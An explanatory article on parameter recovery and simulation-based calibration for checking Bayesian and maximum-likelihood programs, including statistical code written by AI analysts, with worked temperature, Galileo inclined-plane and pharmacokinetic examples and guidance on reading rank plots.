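# Parameter recovery and simulation-based calibration for statistical models fitted by AI analysts

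## What are these checks, and why do AI-written analyses need them?

Parameter recovery and simulation-based calibration (SBC) are two methods for testing a statistical analysis with simulated data. The tester chooses a true answer, simulates data in which it holds, and checks whether the analysis finds it. Statisticians developed both methods for code that people wrote, but AI analysts (language models that write and run analysis code, usually as agents) now write more and more of the code used in statistical analyses.

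A statistical program can run from start to finish, return plausible numbers and still be wrong. Anyone can see when a sorting routine has failed, because the list is out of order, but an error in a program that estimates how well a vaccine works is harder to spot because nobody knows the true effect. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, observe that an algorithm always returns some result, and that without validation we have no idea how good that result is.

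Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, point out that when a fit to real data looks bad, the fault may lie in the computation or in the model, and it can be impossible to tell which. With simulated data, the true values are known, so the analyst can compare the estimates with them. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, argue that in many cases simulation is the only feasible way to verify that a model and the algorithm fitting it work together as intended.

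### A Bayesian analysis small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a laboratory measures the same temperature difference 25 times. The measurements follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) around the true difference, μ, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, which the laboratory knows from the instrument's history. The analysis has to estimate μ, the unknown *parameter*.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of the parameter is before we see the data. Here the prior is μ ~ Normal(0, 1), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so μ has about a 95% probability of being between −2 and 2. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data given each possible value of μ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the *posterior*, the distribution of μ given the data.

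In this example the posterior has an exact formula. Write ȳ for the average of the 25 measurements. As a function of μ, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−25(μ − ȳ)²/8), where 8 is twice the variance of a single measurement (2² = 4). The prior is proportional to exp(−μ²/2). Multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives

−½ [ μ² + 6.25 (μ − ȳ)² ]

because 25/4 = 6.25. Completing the square turns this into

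−½ × 7.25 × (μ − (6.25/7.25) ȳ)² + a constant.

That is the exponent of another normal distribution, with mean (6.25/7.25)ȳ = 0.862ȳ and standard deviation 1/√7.25 = 0.371. The posterior mean is therefore a weighted average of the sample mean, with weight 0.862, and the prior mean of zero, with weight 0.138. If the measurements average 1.2 degrees, the posterior mean is 1.03 and the central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.31 to 1.76.

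Most models in practical use have no such formula, so analysts use a *sampler* instead. A sampler is an algorithm, usually Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), that moves at random through the possible parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It produces a few thousand draws, whose average approximates the posterior mean and whose spread approximates the posterior standard deviation.

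Few analysts write their own sampler. *Probabilistic programming languages* such as Stan, PyMC and NumPyro let them write down the prior and the likelihood, and then apply a general-purpose sampler to the model. In Stan the whole temperature example is this:

```
data {
  vector[25] y;
}
parameters {
  real mu;
}
model {
  mu ~ normal(0, 1);   // prior
  y ~ normal(mu, 2);   // likelihood
}
```

### The generator and the fitting program

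Each check needs two pieces of code. The *generator* draws parameter values, or takes values the analyst picked, and simulates data from them. In the temperature example, it draws μ from Normal(0, 1) and then 25 measurements from Normal(μ, 2). The *fitting program* is the code being tested, which includes the statistical model as written and the algorithm that estimates its parameters. It receives the 25 measurements but not the value of μ used to simulate them.

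In a parameter recovery study, the analyst chooses parameter values, uses the generator to simulate data from them, and runs the fitting program on the data. The estimates should match the chosen values to within roughly the uncertainty the program reports.

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) repeatedly draws true parameter values from the prior, simulates a dataset from them, and refits the model to that dataset. If the simulation and fitting both work correctly, each true value is equally likely to take any rank among the posterior draws from its dataset, so lopsided or bunched ranks point to an error.

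Both checks therefore require writing the model twice, once to simulate data and once to fit the data. Stan's *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter of the language's documentation, calls this duplication "a blessing and a curse" because it means more work and twice the chance of a mistake, but comparing the two versions can reveal a mistake. A mismatch doesn't show which part is wrong. *What is SBC?*, a guide to an R package for simulation-based calibration, describes a failure as a mismatch somewhere between the generator, model and algorithm.

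The same guide advises against deriving the data generator automatically from the model, because any bug in the model would carry over into the simulated data and the check would test only the fitting algorithm. Ideally, different people write the generator and the model so that the two are independent. An AI analyst that writes both in one session offers much less of that independence.

### Galileo's inclined plane

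In June 2026, Bob Carpenter, one of Stan's developers, published an example of what AI analysts now do. He asked Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, for a case study on Galileo's experiment with a bronze ball rolling down an inclined channel. Galileo timed each roll by weighing the water that drained from a vessel during it.

Carpenter recounts the exercise in *LLM-generated Stan case study on Galielo’s inclined plane experiment* (2026). He typed what he calls a sloppy prompt in a couple of minutes, and Claude finished in well under five minutes. He lists himself as the author because he is responsible for the result, but says Claude wrote all the text and code.

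The product, *Estimating g from Galileo’s Water Clock* (2026), estimates the gravitational acceleration g and the size of the weighing errors, σ. Its model gives the mass of water collected while the ball rolls a distance d as

w = r √(2κd / (g sin θ))

where r is the rate at which water leaves the vessel, θ is the angle of the slope, and κ is a factor of 7/5 that accounts for a solid ball rolling rather than sliding. No measurement of Galileo's enters. The Python code sets g to 9.81 m/s² and σ to 3 grams, simulates 25 rolls (five at each of five distances from 1 to 5 metres) and hands the simulated weights to a Stan program. This is what came back:

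| Parameter | True value | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g (m/s²) | 9.81 | 9.83 | 0.089 | 9.69 to 9.99 |
| σ (grams) | 3 | 3.27 | 0.498 | 2.57 to 4.16 |

The case study checks parameter recovery on a single simulated dataset, and the check passes. R-hat, which measures disagreement between separate runs of the sampler and should be close to 1, was 1.00 for both parameters.

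The other check was Carpenter's own reading. He found nothing to object to in the account of the experiment, the mathematics, the Stan code, the simulation or the plot, and would have given a student an A for the work. The only defect he mentions is that the document didn't render properly until he asked Claude a follow-up question and inserted a line of configuration by hand. He reports no SBC run and no fit to real measurements.

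This is a good result for a simple, well-documented problem, and the reader was about as qualified as a reader could be. The simulated dataset adds some support for his verdict, but less than the close match in the table might suggest. Gelman and colleagues say that a single simulation will often reveal blatant errors but isn't enough to declare that everything works.

The factor κ illustrates an error that parameter recovery would catch and one it would miss. If only the Stan program had left κ out, the estimate of g would have been about 7.0 (9.81 divided by 1.4), an obvious error. But the Python code sets κ once and passes the same value to both the simulation and Stan, so a wrong value would cancel out and the program would still recover 9.81.

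The value 7/5 may be wrong for a grooved channel. It holds for a ball that touches the surface at one point, but a ball that rests on the two edges of a groove turns about a shorter radius, so its κ is larger. If the real value were 1.6, the same program fitted to real water weights would estimate g at about 8.6, and no amount of data simulated from this code could reveal the error.

### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

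Programmers usually guard against mistakes with unit tests, which are short automatic checks on pieces of code. An obvious way to use an AI analyst is to have it write a statistical program, test it, and revise it until the tests pass. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined how useful a pass is when it means only that the program compiles, runs and returns finite draws of the right shape. Such tests don't check the prior or the likelihood, so a badly wrong program can pass just as a correct one does.

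A one-character slip in the temperature example shows this. Stan's normal distribution expects a standard deviation, but many textbooks write the variance in that position, so an analyst might easily type `normal(mu, 4)` in the likelihood instead of `normal(mu, 2)`. The program still compiles, runs and returns draws of μ, but it treats each measurement as twice as noisy as it is. The weight on the sample mean drops from 0.862 to 0.610, and the posterior standard deviation rises from 0.371 to 0.625. For measurements that average 1.2, the correct program gives a 95% interval of 0.31 to 1.76 and the faulty one gives −0.49 to 1.96. Because the faulty interval includes zero, an analyst using it would report that the temperature difference might be zero instead of reporting a positive difference.

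People make such slips too. In the Stan chapter on SBC, the example headed "When things go right" states a normal model, but the code beneath it simulates from a Student-t distribution, which produces more extreme values. That code also compiles and runs. Xu and colleagues found that 15–47% of the runnable programs that language models wrote from scratch used a model that was wrong for the data, and the unit tests flagged none of them.

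Statistical software provides warnings through sampler diagnostics such as R-hat. These are useful, but they concern whether the sampler has explored the posterior of the program it was given. Gelman and colleagues note that they cannot protect against a program that computes correctly but encodes a different model than the user intended. With a 4 in place of the 2, the sampler would explore the wrong posterior without difficulty. Even when the diagnostics do signal trouble, they don't indicate in which direction the estimates are off, or by how much, according to *Simulation-based calibration checking*, a chapter from the makers of ArviZ, a Python library for examining Bayesian models.

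This matters for agents that work from such signals alone. In *AutoStan*, an experiment its author described on Stan's user forum, the coding agent Claude Code received a dataset and a short description and repeatedly revised a Stan model. Its only feedback was the sampler's log and a score for how well the model predicted data kept out of the fit. On one dataset with outliers, the agent moved from a plain linear regression to a model with a separate component for the outliers. But neither signal measures how close a parameter estimate is to the true value, and Gelman and colleagues warn that in some models very different parameter values can give comparable predictions. That may be tolerable when the aim is a forecast, but not when the aim is to learn g.

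Better unit tests exist. Grosse and Duvenaud (2014), in *Testing MCMC code*, start from the awkward fact that a sampler's output is random, so there is no single correct output to test against, and that buggy code may still make sensible-looking predictions. Their example is a typing error, 0.51 for 0.5, in a sampler for a clustering model. It makes one variance about 2% too large, which nobody would be likely to spot in the results. They catch it by testing an identity. For any two values x and x′ of a variable, with everything else (z) held fixed, the code must satisfy

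p(x′ | z) / p(x | z) = p(x′, z) / p(x, z)

to about ten decimal places. The left side uses the formula that the sampler draws from, and the right side uses the joint probability of the whole model, which the programmer writes as a separate function. *AI4BayesCode* (2026), a system in which a language model writes samplers from plain-language descriptions, puts its output through more than twenty checks for faults that compile and run but yield incorrect posteriors, among them wrong parameterizations and invalid update steps.

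A test like Grosse and Duvenaud's checks one formula at a time by comparing two pieces of the same author's code, so it passes if the author has misunderstood the model in both. Grosse and Duvenaud say that unit tests caught most of the mistakes they know of in their own work, but that even the most thorough tests miss some subtle bugs. To catch those, they run the whole sampler against data simulated from the model.

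## How is a parameter recovery study run, and what does its result show?

A parameter recovery study repeats the whole analysis many times, from simulated data to final estimates. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, Wilson and Collins (2019) call such a study a crucial part of any model-based analysis. Most of the work is choosing what to simulate and deciding what counts as a match between the estimates and the true parameter values.

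### Choosing what to simulate

The simulated data should resemble the real data, and Gelman and colleagues advise matching its size, shape and structure. A program that recovers its parameters from 10,000 observations may fail to recover them from the 40 that an experiment produced. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* used 200 simulated participants, who did the same task as the human ones, with four blocks of 50 choices and payoffs that followed one of the sequences from the experiment.

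The true values need to be chosen with the same care, because how well a parameter is recovered can depend on its true value. Wilson and Collins demonstrate this with a model of a player who chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. A learning rate, α, sets how far each result shifts the player's expectations, and a second parameter, β, sets how consistently the player picks the machine that seems better. They simulated 1,000 players, each making 1,000 choices, and refitted the model to each player's choices. The estimates of β were good when the true value was between 1 and 10, and worse outside that range. Two players with very high values of β both choose the better machine almost every time, so their choices hardly differ.

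Poor recovery at extreme parameter values matters only if real people have such values. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating over the range of values estimated from real data or reported in earlier publications. For a completely new model, they suggest using as wide a range as possible.

*A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* kept its simulated parameter values even closer to its data. It took 100 combinations of parameter values from posteriors fitted to real participants. Each combination was a single draw from one participant's posterior, which preserved any dependence between the parameters. The study then simulated 100 sets of responses for each combination. Gelman and colleagues suggest a similar procedure, and say that its statistical properties are unclear but that it has helped them in practice.

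Some true values can hide an error. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) reports that several good programmers have used a variance in place of a standard deviation, as in the temperature example, when simulating data in the statistics package Stata. Nobody will notice this mistake if the standard deviation is 1, because the variance is then also 1.

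Morris and colleagues recommend first simulating one very large dataset to check that the generator works as intended, and recording the state of the random number generator before every repetition. If the fit to dataset 4,120 of 5,000 fails, the analyst can recreate that dataset and find out why. The number of failed fits is also a result to report, because the datasets that cause failures are unlikely to be a random selection and leaving them out can distort the other results.

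### Bias, error and coverage

Suppose the tester simulates S datasets from the same true value θ, and the program returns an estimate θ̂ₛ and a 90% interval for each one. Three measures summarise the comparison:

bias = (1/S) Σ θ̂ₛ − θ

root mean squared error (RMSE) = √[ (1/S) Σ (θ̂ₛ − θ)² ]

coverage = (number of intervals that contain θ) / S

Bias is the average error, in which overestimates and underestimates offset each other. RMSE is the typical size of an error, including the bias and scatter of the estimates. Coverage tests the program's reported uncertainty.

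These measures have sampling error of their own, because S is finite. The Monte Carlo standard error of a coverage c is

√( c(1 − c) / S )

which is 0.03 for a coverage of 90% and 100 datasets. A program with exactly the right coverage could therefore easily score 87% or 93%. Getting the standard error down to half a percentage point for a 95% interval takes 1,900 datasets.

The standard error of the estimated bias is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by √S, where S is the number of simulated datasets. *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* used this formula to choose S. It assumed that the estimates would have a variance of at most 0.1 and set a target standard error of 0.01, which required 0.1/0.01² = 1,000 datasets.

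Such calculations are rare. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine* that included simulation studies. Ninety-three didn't mention Monte Carlo standard errors, and of the 87 that reported the number of datasets, only four gave any justification for it.

### A correct program that seems to fail

The temperature example is simple enough to calculate these measures exactly, without simulation. The average of the 25 measurements varies around μ with a standard deviation of 0.4 (2/√25), and the posterior mean is 0.862 times that average. If μ is 2, the posterior mean is 1.72 on average, a bias of −0.28. The 90% interval extends 0.61 degrees on either side of the posterior mean and contains that true value in only 83% of datasets.

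The table gives the same measures for other values of μ and for the faulty program from the previous section, which has `normal(mu, 4)` instead of `normal(mu, 2)`.

| True μ | Program | Bias | RMSE | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | correct | 0 | 0.34 | 92% |
| 0 | faulty | 0 | 0.24 | 100% |
| 1 | correct | −0.14 | 0.37 | 90% |
| 1 | faulty | −0.39 | 0.46 | 100% |
| 2 | correct | −0.28 | 0.44 | 83% |
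| 2 | faulty | −0.78 | 0.82 | 84% |

A tester who simulated 1,000 datasets at μ = 2 and expected 90% coverage would wrongly conclude that the program was broken. The prior makes values near zero more plausible than values near 2, so it pulls every estimate towards zero, as it should in a Bayesian analysis. This lowers coverage below 90% when the true value is 2 and raises it above 90% when the true value is 0. Gelman and colleagues explain that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage only on average over the prior, which is the average that SBC uses.

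At μ = 2 the faulty program has almost the same coverage as the correct one because, although its estimates are much further off, its intervals are so wide that they usually contain the true value. Morris and colleagues propose a measure that separates these two effects, called bias-eliminated coverage, which is how often the interval contains the average of all the estimates instead of the true value. At μ = 2 this is 92% for the correct program and nearly 100% for the faulty one, which shows that the faulty program's intervals are too wide. Comparing the posterior standard deviation with how much the estimates vary from dataset to dataset also shows this. The faulty program's posterior standard deviation is 0.625, but its estimates vary by only 0.244. For the correct program, the figures are 0.371 and 0.345.

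The table also shows that a single simulated dataset can prove little. If the tester simulated one dataset at μ = 2 and checked whether the 90% interval contained the true value, the correct program would pass 83% of the time and the faulty one 84%. In the Galileo case study, which relied on one dataset, intervals twice the correct width would also have contained 9.81.

### Fits without a prior

Many analyses use no prior. The most common alternative is maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable and puts a confidence interval around them. In the temperature example, the maximum likelihood estimate is the average of the measurements. It is unbiased, and its 90% interval (0.66 degrees either side) covers the true value 90% of the time, whatever μ is. Bürkner and colleagues define frequentist calibration as correct coverage at a fixed true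 value. A recovery study at fixed values is therefore a fairer test of a maximum likelihood program than of a Bayesian one.

Coverage can fall below the nominal level even when the code is correct. Morris and colleagues note that some standard methods, including logistic regression, are biased in small samples, and that coverage can be poor when an interval assumes normally distributed estimates but the estimates aren't normal.

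The search for the best-fitting values can also go wrong. An optimiser adjusts the values from a starting point until it can't improve the fit, and it may miss a better fit elsewhere. Wilson and Collins recommend repeating the search from many random starting points and keeping the best result. If recovery improves with more starting points, the search was causing errors.

Mixed-effects models, which are common in medicine and psychology, give each subject their own parameter values and estimate how much those values vary across the population. A recovery study of such a model should check the estimates of this variation as well as those of the typical values. In pharmacometrics, the modelling of how drugs move through the body and act on it, researchers call a recovery study stochastic simulation and re-estimation.

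Some studies judge recovery by fixed limits. *Predicting Antibiotic Effect of Vancomycin Using Pharmacokinetic/Pharmacodynamic Modeling and Simulation* accepted a bias of up to 15% of the true value and an RMSE of up to 35%. These limits are easy to apply, but whether a program passes can depend on which true value the tester picked. The correct temperature program has a relative bias of −14% at both μ = 1 and μ = 2, which is within the limit. Its relative RMSE is 22% at μ = 2, which passes, and 37% at μ = 1, which fails. Neither percentage is defined at μ = 0, because both divide by the true value.

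### What a high correlation can hide

Psychologists often summarize a recovery study with the correlation, r, between the true parameter values and their estimates. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* used 200 simulated datasets and described correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 as robust. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* uses a scale from poor, for an r below 0.5, to excellent, for an r above 0.9.

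But a correlation is high whenever the points lie close to a rising straight line, even if the estimates are far from the true values. If the tester draws μ from the prior many times, the correct and the faulty temperature programs both score r = 0.93, because each program's estimate is the sample average multiplied by a constant, and multiplying by a constant doesn't change a correlation. The faulty program would be graded excellent even though it shrinks its estimates by 39% on average. The correlation also ignores the intervals, so it can't show that they are too wide or, more dangerously, too narrow.

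The score, r, also depends on how widely the tester spreads the true values. For the same correct program, r is 0.78 when the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.99 when it is 3. A tester can therefore raise a program's score from good to excellent just by simulating more extreme values.

The slope of a line fitted through the estimates is 0.86 for the correct program and 0.61 for the faulty one, so it does distinguish them. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports a slope and a standardised bias alongside r for each parameter. *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan* also reports coverage. Its correlations are all 0.93 or higher, but its coverage is more convincing evidence. The 50% intervals contained the true value in 47–52% of datasets, and the 95% intervals did so in 93–95%.

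Wilson and Collins also strongly recommend plotting the estimates against the true values, because recovery may work in only part of the range. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), for example, the model recovered learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 when the simulated decisions had little noise. For most true learning rates above 0.5, the average estimate barely changed with the true rate and depended mainly on the amount of noise.

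### Finding the cause of poor recovery

Wilson and Collins say that poor recovery indicates either a bug, which in their experience is fairly likely, or an experiment too small for the model. Recovery can also be poor because two parameters have effects that cancel out, so that no amount of the same kind of data could separate them. An analyst who mistakes one cause for another could spend days debugging correct code or collect more data that can't help.

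The obvious test for too little data is to simulate much larger datasets. Wasmann, Svensson and colleagues (2020) did this in *Normal fat mass cannot be reliably estimated in typical pharmacokinetic studies* for a formula that predicts how body size affects clearance, the rate at which the body removes a drug. The formula adds a person's fat-free mass to a fraction of their fat mass. The fraction, Ffat, is 0 if fat makes no difference and 1 if a kilogram of fat counts as much as a kilogram of fat-free mass.

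They simulated 1,000 studies of 30 people each, a typical size, and refitted the same mixed-effects model to every one. These were the results for a drug with a true Ffat of 0.5:

| Parameter | True value | Median estimate | Middle 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance (litres per hour) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| Ffat for clearance | 0.5 | 0.51 | −0.11 to 2.1 |
| Variation in clearance between people | 30% | 28% | 20% to 36% |

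The median estimate of Ffat was almost equal to the true value, so the method would have looked accurate if only the bias had been reported. But a single study could easily have found that fat makes no difference, or that it counts twice as much as other tissue. When Wasmann and colleagues simulated studies of 10,000 people, the estimates clustered closely around the true value, so the model and code were sound and 30 people were too few. A hundred people were also too few, because for a drug with a true Ffat of 1, the middle 95% of estimates still included both 0.5 and 2.

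The imprecision could matter for dosing. For a man who weighs 160 kg, of which 70 kg is fat-free, the formula with the true Ffat of 0.5 predicts that he clears the drug 1.31 times as fast as the reference man, who weighs 100 kg with 60 kg fat-free. With the extreme estimates in the table, the prediction would range from 1.06 to 1.55 times as fast. The study was close to a best case, with eight blood samples per person, low measurement error and data simulated from the same model that the program fitted.

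Some parameters cannot be identified from the data. In the example of Galileo's inclined plane, g and κ appear in the formula for the mass of water only as the ratio κ/g. If the Stan program had estimated both, a κ of 1.4 with a g of 9.81 would have fitted as well as a κ of 1.6 with a g of 11.21. A million more rolls of the ball would determine the ratio very precisely but provide no information about g alone.

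*Parameter Identifiability of Fundamental Pharmacodynamic Models* (Janzén, Bergenholm and colleagues, 2016) gives the equivalent case for a drug taken by mouth. Blood concentrations depend on F/V, where F is the fraction of the dose that reaches the bloodstream and V is the volume in which the drug spreads out. The data determine only this ratio. The model can still predict concentrations correctly, but its separate estimates of F and V have no biological meaning. Janzén and colleagues call such a model *structurally* unidentifiable. The Ffat model is identifiable in principle but not in practice with 30 people, which they would call a problem of *practical* identifiability.

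Plotting the parameter estimates against each other can reveal the trade-off. Wilson and Collins advise simulating from uncorrelated true values, because any correlation between the estimates then suggests that changes in one parameter can offset changes in another. In the Galileo example, maximum likelihood fits from different starting points would scatter along the line g = 7.0κ. In a Bayesian fit, the posterior draws would lie along that line, and only the priors would determine where.

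Another test is to fix one of the parameters at its true value. If the program then recovers the other, changes in one parameter had been offsetting changes in the other. Janzén and colleagues analysed 16 common models of drug effects and found that fixing either of two particular parameters made all of them identifiable. With real data, the fixed value must come from another source, and if it is wrong, the other estimate will be wrong too.

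*Profile likelihood* is a more systematic version of the same test. The analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits the others each time, and plots how well the model fits. According to *Identifiability investigation of within-host models of acute virus infection*, a clear U shape means that the data can determine the parameter, while a flat curve means that the other parameters can make up for any change in it.

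The program's standard errors are a less reliable guide. Janzén and colleagues fitted an unidentifiable model to simulated data from several starting points and got very different standard errors, some of them small. An analyst who had run only one of those fits could have confidently reported a meaningless number.

More data usually makes a coding error easier to see. If the error biases the estimates by a fixed amount, the intervals narrow around the wrong value as the dataset grows, and coverage falls towards zero. Without κ in the Stan program, the estimate of g would stay near 7.0 however many rolls the analyst simulated. Bias from a prior, by contrast, fades with more data. With 2,500 temperature measurements instead of 25, the correct program's bias at μ = 2 shrinks from −0.28 to −0.003 and its coverage rises to 90%.

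The faulty temperature program is harder to detect. With 2,500 measurements its bias is only −0.013, so an analyst looking only at the estimates would see nearly perfect recovery. But its coverage is above 99%, because its intervals are still about twice as wide as they should be. The analyst therefore needs to check coverage as well as bias in the run with extra data.

An error in one part of a model can also bias parameter estimates in other parts. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* reports a recovery study of a model of fast decisions. When the researchers dropped one parameter from the fitted model but kept it in the simulation, three of the other parameters were markedly underestimated and two were markedly overestimated. Someone who saw only those five estimates might look for the error in the wrong part of the model.

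Gelman and colleagues recommend simplifying the model until recovery works to locate an error. The analyst can then look for the fault among the parts that were removed. Morris and colleagues suggest including a method whose properties are known. In the temperature example, this could be the average of the measurements with its standard interval. If the average recovers μ and its interval has 90% coverage across the simulated datasets, the generator is probably right, and the analyst should look for the error in the fitting program.

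## How does simulation-based calibration work?

A recovery study at fixed true values can fail a correct Bayesian program. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) avoids this by drawing the true values from the prior. It has five steps:

1. Draw a true parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from that value.
3. Run the fitting program on the dataset and keep M draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the M draws are below the true value. This count, a whole number from 0 to M, is the true value's *rank*.
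5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are S ranks, and test whether they spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to M.

Here is one repetition for the temperature example, with M = 9. Suppose the generator draws μ = 0.80 and then 25 measurements that average 1.10. The correct posterior has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.37, and nine draws from it, sorted, might be

0.41, 0.62, 0.77, 0.85, 0.93, 1.01, 1.12, 1.30, 1.52

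Three of these are below 0.80, so the rank is 3. A single rank can't show whether the program is correct, because a correct program is equally likely to produce any rank from 0 to 9. Over 500 repetitions, it should produce each of the ten ranks about 50 times.

The procedure only works if the analyst can draw from the prior. This rules out the "flat" prior some analysts use, which treats every number from minus infinity to infinity as equally plausible. In *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006) see little reason to prefer such a prior to a very wide but proper one, which would allow the program to be tested. They warn that very wide priors may still produce simulated values too large for the computer to handle.

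### Why every rank is equally likely

Write θ for the true value and y for the dataset. The generator draws θ from the prior p(θ) and then y from the likelihood p(y | θ). The rules of probability allow the same joint distribution to be written in another way:

p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(y) p(θ | y)

The right-hand side describes drawing the dataset y first, then drawing the parameter θ from the posterior for that dataset. This gives pairs of θ and y with the same distribution as the left-hand side, so the true parameter value, given the dataset, is itself a draw from the posterior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) derive SBC from this identity in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*.

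If the fitting program is correct, its M draws also come from p(θ | y). The true value and these draws are then M + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among them, with probability 1/(M + 1) for each. Because this is true for every dataset, the ranks are also uniformly distributed across all datasets.

Talts and colleagues reach the same result by direct calculation. Let u be the share of the posterior that lies below the true value. Each draw then falls below the true value with probability u, so the rank follows a binomial distribution with M trials. With a correct posterior, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and averaging over u gives

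P(rank = r) = ∫₀¹ C(M, r) uʳ (1 − u)ᴹ⁻ʳ du = 1/(M + 1)

where C(M, r) is the number of ways to choose r draws out of M. An incorrect posterior usually makes some values of u more common than others, and the ranks become uneven in the same way.

The proof holds for any amount of data and any shape of posterior, so the ranks are exactly uniform even for a dataset of three observations. SBC also tests intervals of every width at once. A recovery study might check only whether 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, whereas uniform ranks imply that the 50% and 99% intervals also have the right coverage, to within the precision that M draws allow.

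### Reading a rank plot

The faulty temperature program, with `normal(mu, 4)` in place of `normal(mu, 2)`, reports a posterior standard deviation of 0.625, but its actual errors are smaller. The posterior mean is 0.610 times the sample average, so it misses 39% of μ and picks up 61% of the noise in the average. The prior gives μ a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 4/25 = 0.16, so the standard deviation of the error is

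√(0.390² × 1 + 0.610² × 0.16) = 0.460

The program therefore claims 1.36 times as much uncertainty as its errors justify, and its 90% intervals contain the true value in 97.4% of datasets. The true value rarely lies in the tails of such a wide posterior, so the ranks pile up in the middle. With 99 posterior draws and 500 datasets, these are the expected counts in ten bins of ten ranks each:

| Ranks | 0–9 | 10–19 | 20–29 | 30–39 | 40–49 | 50–59 | 60–69 | 70–79 | 80–89 | 90–99 |
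|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Faulty program | 21 | 43 | 56 | 63 | 67 | 67 | 63 | 56 | 43 | 21 |

Even a correct program won't produce exactly 50 in each bin. Talts and colleagues add a grey band to the histogram that covers 99% of the chance variation in a single bin. Here the band runs from about 33 to 68. Chance could explain the tall bins in the middle, but not the nearly empty ones at the ends.

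A central hump like this one means that the posterior is too wide. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value is often above or below most of the draws, and the histogram has a U shape. Talts and colleagues produced this shape by drawing the true slope of a regression from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 and fitting the model with a prior standard deviation of 1.

A sloping histogram means that the posterior draws are biased in the opposite direction to the ranks. If the draws are too high, few of them fall below the true value, so low ranks are too common. Talts and colleagues found this in the "eight schools" model, a standard test case that estimates the effect of a training course in each of eight schools. The parameter τ is the standard deviation of the effects between schools. In one common way of writing the model, the posterior has a narrow region at small values of τ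 that is hard to sample, so the draws of τ are too large. When they rewrote the model in an equivalent form that is easier to sample, the ranks were uniform.

Published papers sometimes reverse the meanings of the hump and the U. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) takes a U as a sign that the posterior is too wide and a hump as a sign that it is too narrow. *Voxel-wise Bayesian Estimation for Multi-Population Positronium Lifetime Imaging* (2026) makes a similar mistake by treating ranks that stay away from the tails as evidence of overconfidence. Even Talts and colleagues describe the ranks behind a hump as "biased towards the extremes", although their plot shows them in the middle. An easy way to remember which is which is to imagine a posterior a hundred times too wide. The true value would always be close to its centre, with about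 half the draws on either side, so the ranks would form a hump.

The shape describes what is wrong with the posterior, but not which line of code is responsible.

Unequal bins can create a pattern even when the program is correct. If the analyst keeps 100 draws, there are 101 possible ranks, which don't divide evenly into ten bins. The formula in *testing uniformity*, a section of Stan's documentation, would put eleven ranks in the first bin and ten in each of the others. With 10,000 datasets, a correct program would then produce about 1,089 results in the first bin and 990 in each of the others, which looks like a small bias. Keeping 99 draws avoids this because the 100 possible ranks divide evenly into ten bins.

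The same arithmetic affects coverage. *A Calibration Audit of a Gaia XP White-Dwarf Main-Sequence Binary Catalog* (2026) uses 50 draws and counts a true value as covered if between 5% and 95% of them lie below it. Only 45 of the 51 possible ranks meet that condition, so a perfect program would have 88% coverage, not 90%.

### Cumulative plots

Whether a histogram looks uneven can depend on how many bins it has. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications*, plot the same 250 values with 20 bins and with 50. Every bar stays inside its 95% limits with 20 bins, but at least one bar falls outside them with 50.

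They recommend a cumulative plot instead, which needs no bins. For each rank r, it shows the share of the S ranks at or below r. If the ranks are uniform, this share rises in a nearly straight line from 0 to 1. They plot the share minus its expected value, because even serious errors bend the line only slightly.

For the faulty temperature program, only 4.3% of the ranks are below 10 instead of the expected 10%, a difference of −5.7 percentage points. The difference reaches its lowest point, about −7, near rank 20, returns to zero in the middle and then rises about as far above zero on the right. A posterior that is too narrow gives the reverse, a rise followed by a dip. Bias gives a single arch or a single trough. The trough is U-shaped and means that the posterior draws are too low, whereas a U in a histogram means that the posterior is too narrow.

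Some of the difference is always due to chance. If the ranks are uniform, the number at or below any given point follows a binomial distribution, so it is easy to calculate limits that contain it 95% of the time. But the curve passes through many points, so even a correct program's curve would cross these limits somewhere much more than 5% of the time. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore widen the limits into a *simultaneous* band, which contains the whole curve 95% of the time when the ranks are uniform. One of their two methods simulates thousands of sets of uniform values, finds the most extreme point on each set's curve, and places the limits so that only 5% of the curves cross them anywhere.

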